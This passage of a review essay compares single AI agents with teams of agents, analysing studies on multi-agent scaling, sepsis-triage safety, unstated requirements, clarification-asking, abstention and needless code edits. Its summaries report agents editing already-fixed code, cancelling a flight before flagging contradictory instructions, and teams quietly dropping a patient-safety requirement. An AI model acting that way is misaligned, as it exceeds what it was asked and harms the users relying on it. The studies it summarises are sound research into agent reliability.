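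The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent, averaged over the models. A rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, which is 28 percentage points, therefore appears as +80.8%.

| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Highest team reported | Lowest team reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 5 | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 3 | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
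| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 2 | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 7 | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting, as in Minecraft) | 4 | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

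Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents gave no general benefit. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are unreliable because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there.

The session records suggest why the extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third had anything useful to do, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. On a question about a merger, by contrast, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others.

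Kim and colleagues gave every design the same task prompts and tools, and they report that each had the same budget of about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. Their other figures are inconsistent with an equal budget. Single agents and centralised teams had nearly the same average success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but single agents had three times as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams used more, the extra computation may explain part of their gain on the finance questions, but it can hardly explain their losses on PlanCraft.

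### Task properties that bear on the choice

| Property of the task | Design it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can finish its parts separately | A team, usually with an orchestrator | The finance gains |
| Each step depends on earlier ones | A single agent | The PlanCraft losses |
| Somebody can list the steps in advance | A fixed workflow | Anthropic's experience with customers |
| It needs many tools | Unclear | Conflicting results |
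| One agent already succeeds often | A single agent | Suggestive |
| Errors are costly | Any design in which something checks the whole result | Independent teams scored lowest on five of six benchmarks |

A task's overall difficulty is a poor guide to whether a team of agents will help. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same, although teams greatly improved results on one and greatly worsened them on the other. The score takes into account how much teams had struggled on each benchmark, which should have made the two easier to tell apart.

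Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead hurts tasks with many tools the most. Yet a decentralised team did best on Workbench, which has by far the most tools of their benchmarks, and they recommend that design for tasks with many tools. Each benchmark has only one tool count, so nobody can separate the effect of the number of tools from the other differences between office tasks and web research.

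The study counts all failures equally, so it provides little information about serious ones. Its most quoted error figures, that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the session records. They are easy to misread as failure rates, but teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

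### How a weak forecast can pick the right design

Kim and colleagues fitted a single equation with 20 coefficients to all the success rates. Its main terms are

success = 0.430 + 0.126 I + 0.166 log(1 + T) + 0.250 P + 0.040 log(1 + n) − 0.236 P × log(1 + n) − 0.096 E × T + 13 other terms

Here, I is a general score for the model's ability, T is the number of tools, P is the single agent's success rate, n is the number of agents, and E is the success rate adjusted for the number of turns. Each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average.

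The two terms that include n but no other team variable give a rule for adding agents. Their sum is (0.040 − 0.236 P) × log(1 + n), which grows with n only if P is below 0.040 ÷ 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of about 45%, above which more agents should do more harm than good. The threshold is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone moves the threshold from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

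The term that represents this saturation effect, P × log(1 + n), is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105), although the paper calls the effect its most robust finding. The coefficient on P passes all the paper's stricter tests, but it mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

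The equation's cross-validated R² is 0.373. That is the share of the variation in success rates that it explains among configurations left out of the fit, so it leaves nearly two thirds unexplained. Yet it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model that used only ability. These results are compatible because choosing a design requires only the right order, not the right success rates. Here is an invented example:

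| | One agent, actual | Team, actual | One agent, predicted | Team, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20% | 40% | 42% | 52% |
| Job 2 | 80% | 60% | 58% | 48% |

The predictions are off by 12 to 22 points. Their squared errors add up to 1,256, and the squared distances of the actual rates from their average of 50% add up to 2,000, so R² is 1 − 1,256 ÷ 2,000, or 0.37. Choosing by these predictions would still give the better design for both jobs, the team for job 1 and the single agent for job 2.

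The 87% is of limited use for predicting which design suits a new task, because the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. A rule that picked whichever design had won on each benchmark might have done as well, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison. Their measurements of coordination also don't add much, since an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360.

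They also tested the equation on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, the equation ranked the hybrid team first and predicted 56% success. Hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, while the best design for each model was either centralised or decentralised and scored 48% to 50%. A developer with a new kind of task would learn more by running two or three designs on a few dozen examples than by relying on the equation.

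### Two requests about leap years

Suppose a company has four services that handle dates. One day a maintainer asks for a list of every place in them that mishandles 29 February, and the next day asks for a fix to every place that mishandles 29 February. The repository, the tools and most of the wording of the requests are the same.

The first request suits a team. Four agents can each read one service and return a short list, and the orchestrator only has to join the lists. If one agent overlooks a bug, the other three lists are still correct.

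In the second request, the maintainer hasn't said whether one year after 29 February 2028 is 28 February or 1 March 2029. Either is defensible, but the services have to agree. If each of four agents independently has an 80% chance of choosing 28 February, the chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴, or 41%. In the other 59% of cases, a customer's subscription ends on different days in different services, although every agent's own tests pass. A single agent can avoid this by choosing one date and using it in every service.

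A centralised team could also do the job if the orchestrator first settled the rule, or asked the maintainer for it, and then gave it to every agent. But the orchestrator would have to notice that a rule was needed. If it had just handled the first request, it could easily split up the second in the same way.

### What Anthropic and Cognition advise

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), who works at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues against splitting a task among agents, mainly because their decisions can conflict. In Yan's example, two agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both agents the full request doesn't solve this, because neither can see what the other is deciding. Yan advised using a single agent with one continuous record of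 its work.

A day later, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* appeared to recommend the opposite. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with helpers running Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

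Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent teams mainly to the number of tokens they use. On a different test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. Kim and colleagues, who tried to hold the token budget constant, found that teams gained only 9.2% on web research. Extra tokens probably explain much of the gap between this gain and Anthropic's, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

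Both companies have since revised their advice. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that some teams of developers spent months on elaborate designs, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes several designs with more than one agent that Cognition now uses. Once the task is named, the companies mostly agree:

| Task | Anthropic | Cognition |
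|---|---|---|
| Searching and reading widely | Several agents in parallel | Helpers that only read are fine |
| Writing one feature | The same agent writes the code and its tests | Only one agent writes |
| Checking finished work | A separate agent with little context | A separate agent with none |
| A large project | Split it where the parts have clean interfaces | A manager splits the work and combines the results |

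Anthropic warns that dividing work by role is often counterproductive. When it gave planning, coding, testing and reviewing to different agents, they used more tokens on coordination than on the work and lost information at every handover. It advises splitting a job only where the parts need different information. Cognition likewise found that manager agents gave overly detailed orders about code they hardly knew, and assumed that the agents under them could see the same information.

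This advice comes from companies' experience with their own products, mostly without controlled comparisons. For instance, Yan reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, 58% of them severe, but does not report how many Devin would have found by checking its own work again.

The companies differ on what information a checker should receive. Cognition's reviewer sees only the changed code, since a short, clean input helps it find subtle bugs. In the leap-year job, if the agent had repaired the date function instead of writing the failing test that the maintainer wanted, this reviewer would see a correct repair. Devin then compares the reviewer's comments with the user's instructions, but that leaves the decision to the agent that misread them. Anthropic's sample checker receives the requirements, but its prompt also says to approve the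 work only if every test passes, so it would have to reject the failing test.

### Requirements that no member of a team owns

A team of agents can also lose track of a requirement that applies only to the job as a whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

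No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the cost limit, so the experiment measured which goal the agents would sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent to a team made up of a project manager and eight coders, all using the same model, and ran each version about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles while keeping out misinformation, Mythos Preview had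 the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Each coder on a team received one module. Compared with single agents, teams less often ran the whole program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents outscored teams on sepsis by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

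That is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. The language model that labelled the behaviours had to support every label with a quotation, but it had first read how each run ended, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the three behaviours explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The coders weren't obviously at fault. They did what the project manager asked, and an agent that rewrites other agents' modules without being asked can also do harm. The failure resembles the bug-fixing agent's because every coder did a familiar kind of job competently, but that job didn't include the requirement that mattered.

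Several plausible remedies did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system, and making every coder responsible for safety. A group chat helped partially on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety document that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work raised it by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they didn't test any more often. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short of the single agent.

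These results cover only Claude models, and "safer" here means accepting a higher cost to treat more patients. A team with no agent responsible for the budget might instead spend too much. For the leap-year job, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one agent with the maintainer's original request and the authority to undo any change that conflicts with it. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead for that kind of requirement.

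### Whether stronger models make the choice matter less

As models improve, teams of agents probably add less to success on a given task, because a better single agent leaves less room for improvement. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 34% to 48%. The models in the scaling study averaged 52% on SWE-bench Verified as single agents. The best systems now reach 97%, so a second agent can hardly improve the score but still adds to the cost.

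Some reasons for using teams of agents are also weakening. Models can now look up tools when they need them instead of reading dozens of descriptions at the start, and harnesses can compress a long record so one agent can keep working. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents and giving the main agent information and tools gradually can improve quality while reducing cost and delay.

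Stronger models also make more designs workable. Cognition let its small model, SWE-1.5, consult a stronger one, but this worked poorly because SWE-1.5 could not identify when it needed help or what to ask. According to Yan, the same arrangement between leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI brought real gains on the hardest problems. As models improve, people also give them larger jobs, such as a week's work across a dozen services. A single agent may again fail at these often enough to make a team of agents worthwhile.

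Safety didn't follow the same pattern. The most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested had the largest gap in safety between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who puts a stronger model into an existing team therefore has to test the team again on its intended task, and can't rely on the model's results as a single agent or the team's results on a different task.

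## Studies of how requirements are stated, asked for and checked

Neither one agent nor a team can reliably meet a requirement that never reaches the model. In the leap-year job, the maintainer may never have written down that the test must fail because of the bug and not a typo. The requirement may be in a contributor guide that the agent opened but didn't act on. Or the agent may have written the test with the requirement in mind but never run it to see why it failed. The finished work could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a longer task description does little to help an agent that skips the check.

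### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, and a script or a language model checked the output against all 20. On average, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

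In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. "The new test must fail" is also conditional, because it applies to reproducing a bug but not to fixing one, so an agent may be unlikely to guess it.

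Even if one model guesses an unstated requirement correctly, the next may not. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim. Across the updates in the study, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages. Agents received the full issue, the short one, or the short one with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full text. All six models did worst with the short issue alone and best with the full one. When told to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing,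 which may have raised these figures slightly, though the agents obtained that information for at most 31% of issues.

### How often agents ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues let agents choose whether to ask questions, and most models rarely asked the right ones at the right time. They gave each agent either a full or a short issue. They also told it either that it could ask if anything was unclear (the neutral prompt) or that asking was critical to success (the strong prompt). In the table, "needless" is the share of full issues where the agent asked anyway, and "missed" is the share of short issues where it didn't ask.

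| Model | Neutral: needless | Neutral: missed | Strong: needless | Strong: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The strong prompt made Llama ask about nearly everything and DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

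How often an agent interrupts users needlessly depends on how many requests are incomplete. With the strong prompt, if 10 requests in 100 were incomplete, Sonnet 3.5 would interrupt needlessly on about 32 of the 90 complete requests and usefully on 9 of the 10 incomplete ones. Sonnet 4 would interrupt needlessly on about 3 and usefully on 8. Sonnet 4 also asked few questions, because it explored the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there.

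An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may have missed a gap in its instructions, or noticed it and carried on. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models, all now old, to judge whether each of 1,000 questions was ambiguous and, separately, to answer it. More than half the questions were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging them. When answering, the models asked for clarification in about 5% of cases at most, and even less often when the prompt included relevant passages.

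This gap is probably smaller than it looks. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct labels came from a tendency to say "ambiguous" rather than from recognizing ambiguity. Telling a model to answer a question also makes it less likely to ask for clarification.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to get agents to ask questions when they recognized that a request was unclear. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish a hard task from a vague request, so Matsnev had the agent report both its confidence in its action and its uncertainty about the request at every step. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 for a complete goal to 1 when critical details were missing, and the agent had to ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. Half of the tasks were incomplete, such as "put a mug somewhere".

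Two measures describe the results:

precision = incomplete tasks where the agent asked ÷ all tasks where it asked

recall = incomplete tasks where the agent asked ÷ all incomplete tasks

On household tasks, GPT-5.1's precision rose from 64% with a single score to 94% with two, and its recall rose from 26% to 48%. DeepSeek-V3.2's recall was already 90% and rose only to 93% with the second score, while its precision fell from 68% to 59% and its task success from 54% to 23%. Matsnev read failed sessions as showing that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task. Across all five models and five benchmarks, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be due to chance. Developers should therefore test such an instruction on the model they use, because one model can lose a lot even when the average barely changes.

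### Whether agents stop when they should

Some problems appear only after the agent has begun work. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one version, but in the other a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means that it should refuse or ask. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 draft, but in the altered version the registry gives the approved year as 2025. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

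The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Newer models may do better. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. If the two abilities were unrelated, we would expect the models to pass about 48% of the pairs (0.806 × 0.591), and they passed 45.7%. Knowing that an agent can do a task is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it will stop when one detail makes the task wrong.

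Not all of these failures did harm. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it didn't take the critical action but never told the user why, which counts as a failure on the benchmark. In another 22%, it took the action. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

In 74% of the failures involving problems that emerged during the work, a tool result had already shown the agent what was wrong, but the agent didn't act on it.

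### Information that the agent sees and does not use

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents use solutions they come across by leaving complete solutions where agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, they put the solution in a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. GPT-OSS-120B saw the file in 81% of runs but read or ran it in only 37%. In AppWorld, the same model saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in 97.5% of runs, but used the command in only 0.5%.

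They then varied how the solution reached the model on Terminal-Bench.

| What the agent received | Success |
|---|---|
| No solution | 44.50% |
| The solution in a file | 55.88% |
| The same, with a message on finding the file to reflect on what it had seen | 60.00% |
| The solution in the task prompt | 76.25% |
| The solution in a file, and an order in the prompt to run it | 81.67% |

Moving the solution from the file into the prompt raised success by 20 points. Part of that gain must come from the runs where the agent never saw the file. The rest is probably not due to agents avoiding the file as a trap, since a language model that read their reasoning found no case of this. In half of the Terminal-Bench runs where the agent saw the file and left it alone, the reasoning never mentioned it.

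A ready-made solution is optional help, though, so an agent that ignores it breaks no rule. The experiment makes it plausible that agents would also overlook a requirement in a contributors' guide, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

Many developers put such requirements in a context file, often named AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the model's input at the start of a session. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without these files on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files the agents generated lowered success in five of eight settings, by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, though neither drop was statistically significant. The generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files the repositories' developers wrote raised success by 2.4%, which wasn't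 significant either, but they did significantly better than the generated ones.

The agents followed the instructions in these files, which led to more testing and exploration and so to higher costs. But the study scored agents on whether their code passed its tests, so an agent could follow a rule such as "edit only the test folder" perfectly without changing its score. The results are a good reason to leave out generated overviews of the repository, but they are weak evidence about whether a context file can convey an unusual requirement. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend the files for that purpose.

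A requirement that makes a task different from the previous one is probably safest in the request itself, as the calendar experiments also suggest, but a model may still not follow it. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that agents often kept acting when the request was just "xxxx". *IFBench* (2025), which tests how well models follow unfamiliar constraints, found that models had overfitted to familiar ones.

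### A check has to be able to change the result

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, studied a situation close to the leap-year job. They gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to each repository. The agents should have left the code alone, though they could change tests and documentation. Across five models, agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, often without having tried to reproduce the bug.

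Telling the models to check first should have solved this. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code unchanged under four prompts.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve it | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then resolve it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if there is nothing to fix, change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

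Instructing the models to reproduce the bug had no effect on one and made the other worse. The instruction helped only when the prompt also included what to do if the bug was gone. In the third prompt, "then resolve it" still calls for an edit regardless of what the check finds. More reasoning made little difference, raising GPT-5.4 mini's rate only from 61.5% at the lowest effort to 65.8% at the highest.

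The fourth prompt worked best, but it also made agents more likely to leave code unchanged when it still needed work. The researchers tested this on 150 tasks to which they had applied a faulty or incomplete fix. With the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the fourth prompt, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The prompt allowed agents to stop but did not specify how thoroughly they had to check first. An incomplete fix may handle the example in the bug report and fail on others, so an agent that tries only that example can miss the problem.

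### A task description for the leap-year job

This version of the maintainer's request makes the differences from a repair explicit.

> Write one new test that reproduces the leap-year bug in the attached report. Do not repair the bug. Add the test to the test folder and change nothing else. The test must fail now because the date function returns the wrong day, and must pass once somebody repairs the function. I want a failing test, so do not try to make all the tests pass. If the bug no longer occurs, tell me how you checked and add nothing. If the report fits two faults, ask me which one I mean before you write the test.

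Each requirement leads to an acceptance check, a test of whether the work is good enough to accept. Suppose the function gives 1 March as the day after 28 February 2028, instead of 29 February.

| Requirement | Acceptance check |
|---|---|
| Change nothing else | Compare the repository before and after, and reject any difference except one new test |
| Fail because of this bug | Run the test on the current code and confirm that it fails by reporting 1 March where it expected 29 February |
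| Not fail for another reason | Run the same test with 2027 and an expected answer of 1 March, and confirm that it passes |
| Pass after a repair | Run the test on a separate copy in which somebody has repaired the function |
| Add nothing if the bug is gone | Call the function on several leap years, including 2000, and confirm the dates |
| Ask if the report fits two faults | Give the agent a deliberately ambiguous report in a trial, and confirm that it asks before writing |

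A developer also has to remove the old check, that all tests pass, from the control loop.

The check with 2027 is useful because a failure alone proves little. SWE-bench counts a test as failing if it throws any error, including one caused by a typo. Its builders therefore kept only tasks with at least one test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, an agent wrote new tests, and the researchers kept those that met the same condition. They still had to correct by hand some tests that accepted only one way of solving the task.

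The bug hasn't been fixed yet, so the maintainer has no finished repair to test against. The agent could write a trial repair in a disposable copy, but if it has misunderstood the bug, the test may pass on that repair even though both are wrong. A trial repair by another agent, or by the person who later fixes the bug, is better evidence that the test is correct.

### The objection that no specification is complete

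This description still leaves out a lot, including which testing library to use, how fast the test should run, and that it should give the same result whatever today's date is. Nobody can list every requirement, and models meet a smaller share of them when a prompt lists many. When Yang and colleagues put a single requirement in a prompt, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% on average, so a typical output missed nearly three. Some requirements conflicted, but the model also missed others that had no obvious conflict.

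An incomplete specification can still be useful, although the objection about completeness is right. Models already meet many requirements by default, so the prompt mainly needs the ones they would otherwise miss. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B by searching for the best subset of 20 requirements to state for each job, while still checking all 20. Average accuracy rose by 3.8%, and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. Checks can therefore cover more requirements than the prompt states, and they can show when a new model stops meeting one that nobody had needed to state.

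When an agent's source task is known, it is sensible to start by stating how the new task differs from it, because that is where the agent's habits will mislead it. No study here tests this directly. A developer could test it by running the leap-year pair of requests with and without the differences spelled out.

Someone still has to notice the differences. A maintainer who doesn't know that developers tuned the agent on repairs has no reason to write "a failing test is the result I want". The developers do know, so they could set the harness to ask, whenever a bug report arrives without a clear instruction, whether the agent should repair the bug or only reproduce it.
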